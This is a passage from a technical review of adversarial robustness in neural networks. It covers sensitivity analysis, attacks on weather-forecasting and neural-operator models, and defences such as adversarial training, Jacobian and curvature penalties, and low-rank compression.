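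The result need not contradict the accounts based on large singular values. Take the matrix diag(10, 0.1), and suppose an attack changes the representation from (3, 3) to (0.3, 4.2). The share of the representation's squared length along the bottom singular direction rises from 50% to over 99%, mainly because its component along the top direction shrinks. The matrix amplifies that component, so when its output changes from (30, 0.3) to (3, 0.42), almost all of the change is along the top singular direction.

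A change along the bottom direction alone could matter if the model rescales each representation to a fixed length before multiplying, as many transformer layers do. Increasing one component then shrinks the others.

### Measurements that separate the causes

The size of the gap says little about the cause. In the linear approximation, the worst perturbation changes a logit margin √n times as much as random noise of the same length does (root mean square), whatever the weights are. A more useful measurement is the direction of the margin's gradient at several hundred inputs:

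1. For each input x, find the nearest training example x′ of another class.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit margin between the two classes at x.
3. Compute the absolute cosine of the angle between this gradient and x′ − x.
4. Scale the gradients to length 1, stack them into a matrix and compute its singular values, to see whether different inputs share sensitive directions.

The cosine is 1 for a classifier that chooses the nearest example, and about 1/√n for a gradient in a random direction (0.018 for CIFAR-10). A value close to 1/√n means the network is insensitive to most of the difference between the two examples. The nearest example is often a poor guide to the class of a photograph, so we should not expect a good image classifier to reach 1. An adversarially trained network with the same design would be a more realistic comparison.

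Low flexibility and feature compression both predict a small cosine, so separating them requires changing the network or its training.

| Suspected cause | Expected measurement | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Low flexibility | Small cosine | A more flexible network, trained in the same way |
| Feature compression | Small cosine | The same network, trained to use more of the input |
| Compressible weights | A few directions shared by many inputs | More even singular values, with the Frobenius norm held fixed |

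If the change in the third row also makes universal perturbations less effective, the weights are a likely cause of the shared directions. Otherwise, the directions may come from a decision boundary that is nearly flat across many inputs.

To test the explanation based on suppressed directions, one can split the change an attack makes to the representation before a weight matrix into parts along the matrix's top and bottom singular vectors. Adding each part separately to the clean representation, before any rescaling, and running the remaining layers would show which part damages the answer. If the bottom part does little by itself, the shift towards suppressed directions is probably a side effect of losing the top part.

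## Sensitivity of weather and physics models

Neural networks are starting to replace numerical solvers, the programs that calculate how a physical system behaves from its equations. This makes instability harder to judge. A small change in today's wind can alter next week's weather, so a large change in the network's forecast may be correct.

### Running the same perturbation through the solver

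Let f be the network, g the solver it replaces, and e(x) = f(x) − g(x) the network's error relative to the solver. A perturbation δ changes the network's output by

f(x + δ) − f(x) = [g(x + δ) − g(x)] + [e(x + δ) − e(x)].

The first bracket is the physical response, as far as the solver represents it. The second is the change in the network's error. One can separate them as follows:

1. Find a damaging perturbation δ, for example by power iteration or PGD on the network.
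2. Run the network and the solver at both x and x + δ.
3. Compare the sizes of the two output changes.
4. Compute the size of the difference between the two changes, because changes of equal size can point in different directions.

For example, a step of 0.025 along (1, −1)/√2 from (4, 3) changes the toy network's output by 1.06. The network's second output rises by 30 for each unit of x₁ − x₂. If the solver's second output rises by 28 per unit, the same step changes the solver's output by 0.99 and the network's error by only 0.07, so the sensitivity is almost entirely physical. If the solver's second output rises by 2 per unit, the solver's output changes by 0.07 and the error by 0.99, so the sensitivity is mostly network error.

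A network can also have the opposite fault and barely respond to a perturbation that changes the solver's output. An attack that maximises the change in the network's output will miss this fault, so one should also search for perturbations that change the solver's output, or that maximise the network's error directly.

The solver also has numerical errors. Repeating its runs on a finer grid or with shorter time steps shows roughly how much of the difference these errors could explain. The solver must also accept the same inputs as the network. This is a problem for the tsunami network because its inputs are measurements of ground motion, while the simulations start from an earthquake. An arbitrary change to the measurements may not match any earthquake that the solver could simulate.

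### Arnoldi singular vectors

Weather services have used singular vectors since the 1990s to choose the starting states for ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of likely weather. The usual method needs two additional programs, one to multiply vectors by the forecast model's Jacobian and one to multiply them by its transpose. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, avoid both by using only ordinary forecasts. They applied their method to the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, a network that Huawei trained on past states of the atmosphere.

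If M(x) is the forecast from state x, then for a pattern q of length 1 and a suitable amplitude h,

Jq ≈ [M(x + hq) − M(x)] / h.

Power iteration would also need products with Jᵀ. The Arnoldi method replaces them with a small matrix H:

1. Choose a random pattern q₁ of length 1.
2. Estimate Jq₁ from the difference between two forecasts.
3. Record in H how much of the result lies along each pattern so far, and subtract those parts. Record the length of the remainder in H too, and rescale the remainder to length 1 to get the next pattern.
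4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each new pattern.
5. Compute the singular vectors of H, and use their entries as weights to combine the patterns into perturbations.

This works only if the output has the same variables as the input, as a weather forecast does. For the matrix J = [3, 4; 0, 5] and a first pattern of (0, 1), the first product is (4, 5). Its component along (0, 1) is 5, and the remainder, (4, 0), gives (1, 0) as the second pattern. The second product is (3, 0), so

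H = [5, 0; 4, 3].

H has the same singular values as J, 6.71 and 2.24, and its leading singular vector gives the correct worst direction, (1, 3)/√10. The result is exact because the two patterns span the whole input space. With fewer patterns than inputs, the method can find only directions that are combinations of those patterns.

Winkler and Denhard perturbed temperature and wind north of 35° latitude, about 13 million values. They measured perturbations by their energy, so that a temperature change of 1 kelvin counts as much as a wind change of 1.93 metres per second. For each starting state, they began with eight random patterns and ran 12 rounds, which produced 96 patterns. They repeated the calculation every day from December 2024 to February 2025.

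In a typical case, one singular value stood out from the rest, and slightly fewer than a third were above 1, meaning that the corresponding perturbations grew. The perturbations were large-scale patterns. Their temperature changes were mostly near the ground, and their wind changes were mostly in the jet streams. In a global run, the perturbations concentrated in the middle latitudes and vanished from the tropics.

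The singular vectors grew from the first forecast step, whereas random noise shrank sharply in the first 24 hours and took about four days to return to its original size. The singular vectors grew at modest rates, which were similar across the six that Winkler and Denhard tracked.

These are probably not the fastest-growing perturbations. Repeated forecasts turn noise into patterns that have already grown, which may differ from the patterns that will grow most. Winkler and Denhard observed that random noise looked much like their singular vectors after 48 hours of forecasting. There are only 96 patterns for 13 million values, so a much more damaging direction could easily lie outside their span.

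The locations make physical sense, since strong winds and temperature contrasts help errors grow in the real atmosphere. But Winkler and Denhard did not run the perturbations through a physical model, so the growth could still be too fast or too slow. Their method needs only forward runs, so they could also apply it to a physical model.

Pangu-Weather appears to be too stable against very small errors. Winkler and Denhard cite a 2023 study by Selz and Craig that compared it with ICON, the German weather service's physical model. ICON strongly amplified such errors, which is known as the butterfly effect, but Pangu-Weather did not. This would count as a strength if models were scored on low sensitivity, but an ensemble of Pangu-Weather forecasts with only tiny differences in their starting conditions would give a misleadingly narrow range.

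### Adversarial weather observations

Two 2025 papers describe searches for perturbations that produce a chosen false forecast. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that starts each forecast step from random noise and removes the noise in stages. Differentiating through all 40 stages would take too much computation, so they approximated each forecast step with two stages when calculating gradients. They perturbed the weather state two days before the target time.

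The attack targeted forecasts for 100 places, chosen at random from the 1,000 most populous urban areas, to create false predictions of extreme weather. At the largest budget, it raised the forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. About a third of that budget was enough to make the forecast wind or temperature extreme, and less than a fifth was enough for rain. The attack also hid real events, removing the heavy rain of Cyclone Amphan from a forecast and moving Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans.

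The budget was 0.25% of the background error, the typical difference between a short-range forecast and the later estimate of the actual weather. It is unclear whether this figure is the size of the perturbation or the increase in total noise. If it is the increase, the perturbation would be about 7% of the background error, because the squares of independent errors add.

The detection results suggest the second reading. Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender who knew the normal noise level exactly could detect the increase in variance. A 0.25% perturbation would raise the variance by about 6 parts per million, which is too little for the test to detect because a variance estimated from about 5 million values has a random error of about 600 parts per million. Yet the test detected 46% of an earlier method's temperature attacks, which had also stayed within the budget on average.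 It detected only about 3% of the new method's wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of its rain attacks.

A perturbation can pass this test and still be physically implausible, because the budget limits the average and spread of each variable's changes but does not require wind, pressure and temperature to stay consistent with one another. Imgrund and colleagues report that the perturbations and the weather leading up to the target looked plausible. However, an attack meant to hide the 2006 European heat wave overshot and produced temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

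*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts more constraints on the perturbation. Its method, WAAPO, can restrict changes to chosen variables and regions, and it penalises extreme values and abrupt changes between neighbouring points. They attacked FourCastNet, another weather network, to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours. Changing only the temperature near the ground moved the forecast close to this target. Changing it only over South America altered the forecast there but did not reproduce the target temperatures.

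They compared the perturbations with random noise that barely affects FourCastNet's average forecast. The temperature perturbation had 0.565 times the norm of this noise, and the South American one had 0.105 times. But the noise covers all 20 variables and the whole globe, while the perturbations are confined to one variable. Per altered value, the global perturbation is

0.565 × √20 ≈ 2.5

times as large as the noise. The South American patch covers about 6% of the grid, which makes the perturbation there about twice as large as the noise. If the inputs are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, the global perturbation is about three quarters of a standard deviation. For temperatures across the globe that is many degrees, so it is hard to call the change imperceptible.

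Both attacks show that the networks are sensitive, but neither shows how much of the sensitivity is physical. Errors in real starting states are larger than the GenCast perturbations and do not normally ruin a two-day forecast, but they are unlikely to line up with the worst direction. Running the perturbed states through a physical model would answer the question. Imgrund and colleagues discuss such cross-checks as a defence, but object that an attack that hides a storm would not prompt a check, and that a disagreement between models would not prove an attack.

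### Attacking the error of a neural operator

A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, such as the initial velocity of a fluid at every point to its velocity at a later time. In practice, both functions are lists of values on a grid. Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, included the solver in the attack and compared three quantities to maximise:

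- The change in the network's output, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.
- The distance from the solver's original answer, ‖f(x + δ) − g(x)‖.
- The error at the perturbed input, ‖f(x + δ) − g(x + δ)‖.

A network that copied the solver perfectly could have large values of the first two quantities, but the third would be zero. Maximising the third efficiently requires differentiating the solver as well as the network.

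The tests covered Burgers' equation (a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid), Darcy flow through a porous material, and the Navier–Stokes equations for a two-dimensional fluid. The table gives the average final error at the perturbed input for each quantity that was maximised.

| Problem and budget | Output change | Distance from original answer | Error at perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, ℓ2 budget 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
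| Burgers, ℓ2 budget 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy, 100 altered grid values | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy, 875 altered grid values | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes, ℓ2 budget 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 |
| Navier–Stokes, ℓ2 budget 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 |

Maximising the error directly gave the highest average in every row. The clearest results are for Burgers, where an eightfold increase in the budget did not raise the error found by maximising the output change. In the directions where the network's output changed most, the solver's output must therefore have changed in much the same way. Sun's analysis of the Jacobians supports this, showing that the network and the solver can share their most sensitive directions, while their difference is often most sensitive to finer ripples in the input.

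For Darcy flow, Sun also tried maximising how far the network's output violates the physical equations. This needs no solver, but the final error stayed at about 0.025 at every budget. An output can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from the right solution.

### Why the top singular vector can be the wrong direction

Let J_e be the Jacobian of the error, which is the network's Jacobian minus the solver's. To first order, a perturbation changes the error from e to e + J_eδ, and half the squared error grows by

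(J_eᵀe)·δ + ½‖J_eδ‖².

For small perturbations the first term dominates, so the worst direction is J_eᵀe. The top singular vector of J_e maximises the second term instead. It changes the error the most, but this change may be perpendicular to the existing error or cancel part of it.

Suppose that

J_e = [2, 0; 0, 1] and e = (0, 1).

The top singular vector is (1, 0). A step of 0.1 along it changes the error to (0.2, 1), which has length 1.02. A step of 0.1 along J_eᵀe = (0, 1) changes the error to (0, 1.1), which is longer, even though this direction has the smaller singular value. (0, 1) remains the worst direction up to a budget of 1/3. For larger budgets, the worst perturbation also moves along (1, 0), because the second term grows with the square of the step.

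J_eᵀe is a weighted sum of singular vectors, like the loss gradient of a classifier, but with the current error e in place of the gradient with respect to the outputs. It is close to the top singular vector only if that vector's weight, σ₁(u₁·e), outweighs the rest. Computing J_eᵀe takes one backward pass through the network and one through the solver, whereas finding σ₁ takes many passes.

Sun compared σ₁ and the length of J_eᵀe as predictors of how much an attack would raise the error. For Darcy flow, Sun tested the original network and six versions trained further. The original had the smallest σ₁ but the largest increase in error under attack, while the version with the largest σ₁ had the smallest increase. The length of J_eᵀe correctly ranked that version as the least sensitive, but it ranked the original fourth of seven. One reason for these mismatches may be that the Darcy attack switches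 grid values between two levels, and a derivative can't reliably predict the effect of such a large change. On Burgers' equation, the length of J_eᵀe tracked the attack results more closely than σ₁ did.

### When a few inputs carry the sensitivity

A faulty sensor may change only one input. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, studied how such sparse changes affect four neural operators that predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger of a kind considered for nuclear reactors. Each has 102 inputs: the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 positions. All four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on ordinary test data.

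Their measure, the effective perturbation dimension, estimates how many inputs carry the sensitivity. If sᵢ is the length of the Jacobian's column for input i, then

d = (s₁ + s₂ + ⋯)² / (s₁² + s₂² + ⋯).

The value of d is 1 if the model is sensitive to only one input and 102 if it is equally sensitive to all 102 inputs. The formula is the same as for the effective rank, but with column lengths in place of singular values. For J = [3, 4; 0, 5], the columns have lengths 3 and 6.40, so d is 1.77.

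Roy and colleagues then searched for damaging changes to at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs. They used differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions without gradients. The attack could replace each chosen input with any value within one standard deviation of its training average. The last three columns of the table give the share of test cases in which the output changed by more than 30%.

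| Network | d | Mean column length | 1 input | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

When the attack changed one input, its success rate was higher on networks with a lower d, apart from the near-tie between NOMAD and MIMONet. When it changed several inputs, d predicted the success rate poorly. S-DeepONet was by far the most vulnerable, while POD-DeepONet, which had the lowest d, became hardly more vulnerable as the attack changed more inputs. NOMAD and MIMONet had almost the same d but very different success rates at ten inputs. With only four networks, even the one-input pattern is weak evidence of a link between d and vulnerability.

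Roy and colleagues conclude that one must combine d with the size of the sensitivity, and they attribute POD-DeepONet's resilience partly to its short columns. But its average column is short mainly because 101 of the 102 inputs have almost no effect. The total sensitivity, √(s₁² + s₂² + ⋯), is roughly 102 times the mean column length divided by √d, or 0.030 for POD-DeepONet and about 0.04 for each of the others. These totals differ much less than the mean column lengths do. A simpler explanation is that further changes achieve little once the attack has changed the one sensitive input. Roy and colleagues also suggest that POD-DeepONet's output, a combination of 32 fixed patterns, limits the possible damage.

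The measure also doesn't capture whether the effects of different inputs add up. The matrices [1, 1] and [1, 0; 0, 1] both have d = 2, but changing both inputs by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat values in sequence, and the attacks concentrated on the last few. The effects of these late values may reinforce one another, which would help explain why three inputs were enough.

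A larger problem is that Roy and colleagues measured the change from the network's original prediction without running the solver at the altered inputs. The attack could raise the inlet speed from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, or 19%. Pressure losses in a channel can grow with the square of the speed, which would make them 42% larger. Some of the reported failures may therefore be correct responses to a different flow. All the successful one-input attacks on three of the networks changed the inlet speed or temperature, the inputs most likely to have a real effect.

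### What a modeller should report

A reader needs the following to tell a fault in the network from physical growth:

- **The perturbation in physical units.** Give the typical and largest change to each variable at the places where it changes. A norm over the whole input can hide a large local change.
- **The norm.** When inputs have different units, state how much a kelvin counts against a metre per second, because the singular vectors depend on this choice.
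- **Both responses.** Report the output changes of the network and the solver for the same perturbation, the size of the difference between them, and the error before and after.
- **What the search maximised.** State whether it was the output change or the error, and whether the search differentiated the solver. If solver gradients are unavailable, run the solver on the most damaging candidates that the network search finds.
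- **Physical consistency.** Say which balances between variables the perturbed input satisfies, and whether the solver accepts it without a sudden adjustment at the start.
- **The spread over cases.** Give the median and the worst results over many starting states and forecast lengths, with random noise of the same size for comparison.
- **The solver's own uncertainty.** Repeat some runs at a different resolution. A disagreement smaller than the resulting change is not evidence of a fault in the network.

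## Filtering inputs and training networks to reduce sensitivity

After computing a network's sensitive directions, one can either filter them out of the input or train the network to respond to them less. Filtering works on a network that is already trained, but it removes signal as well as noise. Training avoids that loss but takes more computation and can lower accuracy.

### Projecting out the sensitive subspace

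Let the columns of a matrix B be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the sensitive subspace. They could be the Jacobian's top singular vectors, or the Householder input basis after making its vectors perpendicular. The matrix

P = I − BBᵀ

removes the part of a vector inside the subspace and keeps the rest. The tsunami and MNIST experiments applied P to a perturbation δ that the researchers had made themselves, so the network received x + Pδ and the clean input x stayed intact.

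An instrument supplies only the sum x + δ. Filtering the sum gives

P(x + δ) = x + Pδ − BBᵀx,

and the last term is the true signal that the filter destroys. Take the earlier example J = [3, 4; 0, 5], with x = (2, 1) and noise δ = (0.03, 0.09) along the worst direction, v₁ = (1, 3)/√10. The noise changes the output by 0.64. Projecting out v₁ prevents this change, but it also subtracts (0.5, 1.5) from x, which changes the output by 10.6.

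The network amplifies signal and noise along v₁ by the same factor, σ₁. Whether removing v₁ helps therefore depends on whether the signal or the noise is larger in that direction, not on how sensitive the network is to that direction.

The Householder basis nearly always contains some of the signal. Its first input vector is ψ₁ = W₁ᵀr₁, where r₁ is the correction made by the first ReLU layer. In a network without biases,

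x · ψ₁ = (W₁x) · r₁ = −‖r₁‖²,

which is nonzero whenever a first-layer unit receives a negative number. In the earlier three-layer example, projecting both input basis vectors out of the clean input (3, −4, −3) leaves (1.17, −0.88, 1.17), and the output falls from 3 to 1.17.

A gentler filter uses prior knowledge of the signal. If μ is the expected input, filtering only the deviation from it removes BBᵀ(x − μ) instead of BBᵀx. If one also knows the variance of the signal, s², and of the noise, n², along a direction, the best linear estimate keeps a fraction s²/(s² + n²) of the measured deviation. This is the Wiener filter, which assumes that signal and noise are uncorrelated. The table gives the mean squared error along one direction.

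| Signal and noise | No filter | Full removal | Best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3, n = 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 (keep 90%) |
| s = 1, n = 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 (keep 10%) |

Full removal works nearly as well as the best filter when noise dominates, as it might for a slowly drifting sensor, but it does great harm when the signal dominates.

The sensitive subspace depends on the clean input, but in practice one has to compute it at the noisy input. An attacker who knows about the filter can also search for perturbations that pass through it, so a fair test runs PGD on the filter and network together. If the subspace is fixed, one can make P the first layer and retrain. The network's output then doesn't depend on the removed directions, though training may make it more sensitive to others.

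### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the input. It chooses the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of

max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss and y the correct answer. For each batch of data, the method runs K steps of PGD to find a damaging δ, then updates the weights as usual with x + δ as the input.

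In regression, the correct answer may change with the input. A weather network trained to give the same forecast for x + δ as for x would learn to ignore real physical effects. The target should instead be the true answer at x + δ, which usually requires running the solver again.

The search for δ accounts for nearly all the extra cost. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, and it cannot start until the previous step has finished. On their MNIST network, Johnson and Rim measured a training time of about

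5.4 + 2.65K seconds per epoch.

Three-step training therefore takes about 13.4 seconds per epoch. Forty-step training took 110.5 seconds, about 20 times as long as ordinary training.

Many other defences have failed once attackers adapted to them, but adversarial training has held up. In August 2026, Johnson and Rim still described it as the standard that researchers measure new proposals against. They divide methods for speeding it up into three groups. Some use the same gradients to update both the perturbation and the weights. Some search for the perturbation in fewer steps, often only one, and need safeguards against the sudden loss of linearity described earlier. The rest replace some or all of that search with a penalty on how the network behaves near each training input.

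### Penalising the Jacobian

Penalising large derivatives with respect to the input goes back to Drucker and LeCun in the early 1990s, who aimed to improve accuracy on new data. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the whole network's Jacobian as a defence against attacks, but they considered this too slow and instead penalised each layer separately.

The usual penalty is λ‖J‖_F², where ‖J‖_F is the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, justify it with the linearised distance to the decision boundary. The gradient of a logit margin is the difference between two rows of J, so its length is at most √2‖J‖_F. To first order, a perturbation that changes the label must therefore have a size of at least

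m / (√2 ‖J‖_F),

where m is the logit margin. They added the penalty in a second phase of training, after the network was already accurate. On MNIST this gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than using the penalty from the start. The distances in the table are average DeepFool perturbations, as a share of the image's ℓ2 norm.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
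|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.2% |
| With adversarial examples | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.4% |
| Both | 98.00% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.0% |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. The comparison with adversarial training is less informative, because the second row uses an early version that mixes perturbed images into the training data rather than the multi-step search. Jakubovitz and Giryes tested only DeepFool, FGSM and an attack that changes one pixel at a time. On MNIST, a penalty on the loss gradient worked better than the Jacobian penalty against the last of these attacks.

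Calculating ‖J‖_F² exactly takes one backward pass per output, or 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it from a single pass. If u is a random vector of length 1 in the space of C outputs, then

‖J‖_F² = C × the average of ‖Jᵀu‖².

For J = [3, 4; 0, 5], the exact squared Frobenius norm is 50. An estimate from one random vector can be anywhere from 10 to 90, but the errors largely cancel over a batch of images. With batches of 100, one random vector per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10.

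The penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm of an MNIST network from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Hoffman and colleagues also report that the penalty protected against PGD better than adversarial training did. However, their adversarial training used single-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, more than 12 times as much.

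A smaller Jacobian norm does not always mean a more robust classifier. Halving every logit halves both the margin m and ‖J‖_F, but leaves the label and the distance to the boundary unchanged. The cross-entropy loss discourages this rescaling because it rises when a correct prediction becomes less confident, but a fair comparison of robustness should still use distances instead of norms.

In regression, the penalty can also suppress sensitivity that the network should have. Suppose the true relation is y = 30u, where u has mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is y = su. Minimising the mean squared error plus λs² gives s = 30/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the slope is 27.3, about 9% too small. If the solver's Jacobian is available, training can instead penalise the difference between it and the network's Jacobian.

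### Penalising curvature

A Jacobian penalty controls the slope only at the training inputs, and the slope may rise sharply a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around each image. They tested whether reducing the curvature directly would also improve robustness.

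Their argument applies the second-order distance formula from the extension of CLEVER to the loss of a two-class network. The length of the loss gradient replaces the slope, and c, the rise in loss needed to change the label, replaces the margin. Where the loss is close to quadratic, no perturbation smaller than this distance can change the label. Using only the gradient's component along the direction of largest curvature gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For c = 1, a gradient of length 1 and a component of length 0.5 along that direction, raising the curvature from nearly zero to 4 reduces the lower limit from 1 to 0.50 and the upper limit from 2 to 0.59.

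Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, γ sets the strength, h is a short step and z is the sign of the loss gradient, scaled to length 1. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same along the step. One direction is enough because the gradient tends to point where the loss curves most. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

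The penalty takes two backward passes, whereas a strong PGD search takes about ten. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained ordinary networks with the penalty for 20 more epochs, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD, using ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255. The table gives each network's accuracy on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
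|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28×10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

(They describe pixel values as running from 0 to 255 and set h to 1.5. A step of that length would move each pixel by only 0.03 grey levels. If the scale was really 0 to 1, the step is 6.9 levels, close to the attack budget, which seems more likely.)

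CURE provided most of the benefit of adversarial training but trailed it by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger. On the larger network, 100 steps of PGD lowered CURE's adversarial accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack only reduced it to 44.5%. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the tests predate AutoAttack.

These results are compatible with the theory that networks are fragile because they are too linear. That theory concerns a large slope built up from many small effects, while CURE keeps the slope from growing as the input is perturbed. A robust network needs both a small slope near the input and low curvature.

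During long adversarial training runs, adversarial accuracy on new images often starts to fall while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent this overfitting.

### Penalising departures from linearity

Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the budget:

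G = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

By definition, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by more than |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + G, so keeping both terms small limits the worst loss. Finding G still requires a search, but according to Johnson and Rim, the penalty allows training to use fewer PGD steps. The method therefore searches less than adversarial training but more than CURE, which checks a single step without searching.

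### Training with the Householder expansion

All the penalties above require derivatives with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim propose one that does not. It uses the output basis of the low-rank Householder expansion, the vectors φ_ℓ obtained by pushing each ReLU layer's correction forward through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. For each training input, the method works as follows:

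1. Run the network to get the logits f(x) and the vectors φ_ℓ.
2. Choose a random scale γ between −1 and 1.
3. For each ReLU layer, add γφ_ℓ to the logits and compute the loss, treating the label predicted at x as correct.
4. Add these losses together, multiply by λ, and add the result to the ordinary loss.
5. Update the weights with one backward pass.

For example, suppose the logits are (5, 3) and one vector φ is (−4, 4). With γ = 0.5 the logits become (3, 5), the label changes, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13. With γ = −0.5 they become (7, 1), and the loss is close to zero. The random sign is important because, if γ were always positive, the network could reduce the penalty by turning φ towards the predicted class instead of shrinking it.

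At each step, the method also resets λ so that the penalty is 1% of the ordinary loss. The gradient calculation must treat λ as a constant, because otherwise the total would be 1.01 times the ordinary loss and the penalty would have no effect. With fixed values of λ and γ, robustness improved but accuracy on clean images fell by 1 to 2 points.

That loss of accuracy may occur because shrinking the vectors φ_ℓ brings the network closer to an affine function, which is too simple to classify MNIST well. Apart from constants due to the biases, the vectors add up to the difference between the network's output and the output of F₀, the network without its ReLUs, so the network would be affine if they were all zero. In the final network the vectors were about a hundred times shorter than in the ordinary one, but it still classified 99.53% of clean images correctly.

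### Results of Householder training

An epoch with this penalty took 12.7 seconds, about as long as one of adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. That is 8.7 times as fast as 40-step training, but about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary epoch. The random Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues took 1.3 to 2 times as long as ordinary training on their networks, so avoiding input gradients does not necessarily save time. The two penalties need to be compared on the same network for both robustness and speed.

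The table gives the accuracy of four MNIST networks under AutoAttack. The two PGD networks trained with a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.075.

| Relative ℓ2 budget | Ordinary | Householder | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

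Johnson and Rim regard the match with PGD training at budgets up to about 0.02 as their main result. The match is weak evidence at 0.010, where the ordinary network correctly classifies only three fewer images in 10,000 than the 40-step network. Larger budgets distinguish the methods better. Householder training achieved 87% of the 40-step network's improvement over the ordinary network at 0.020, 79% at 0.075 and 73% at 0.150. At the largest budget it trailed 40-step training by 15.70 points. The gap was wider under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.150, where Householder training reached 12.57% accuracy and 40-step training reached 47.76%.

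Gradient masking probably does not explain the improvement. In the transfer test described earlier, examples made for other networks fooled this one less often than direct attacks did. AutoAttack also includes a search that uses no gradients.

The evidence is limited to MNIST, and the method provides no certificate (a proof that no perturbation within some radius can change the label). Johnson and Rim chose the network with the highest validation accuracy from 25 random initialisations, and they describe this selection only for their own method. Running all 25 takes nearly three times as long as one 40-step run with the same number of epochs. Johnson and Rim also say that the small differences between methods need checking with more random seeds.

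The penalty never uses the input basis, so the results do not show whether adversarial examples lie in the Householder input subspace. Shrinking φ_ℓ could make the network more stable by reducing how much the later layers amplify any change. Training a network with random corrections in place of the real ones would show whether the expansion itself matters.

### Compressing a network without making it more fragile

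Networks for small devices often need compression, which can make them more sensitive. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) replaces each weight matrix with a product USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is a small r × r matrix. The nonzero singular values of the product are those of S, so one can control them without building the full matrix.

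They keep these singular values close together by adding a multiple of

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖_F, with α² = ‖S‖_F²/r,

to the training loss. R is zero when all the singular values are equal. Their theorem uses R to limit the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. For singular values of 2 and 1, R is 2.12 and the theorem gives an upper limit of 4.5, while the true condition number is 2. In one layer of VGG16, ordinary low-rank training had raised the condition number from 1.97 to 3.38.

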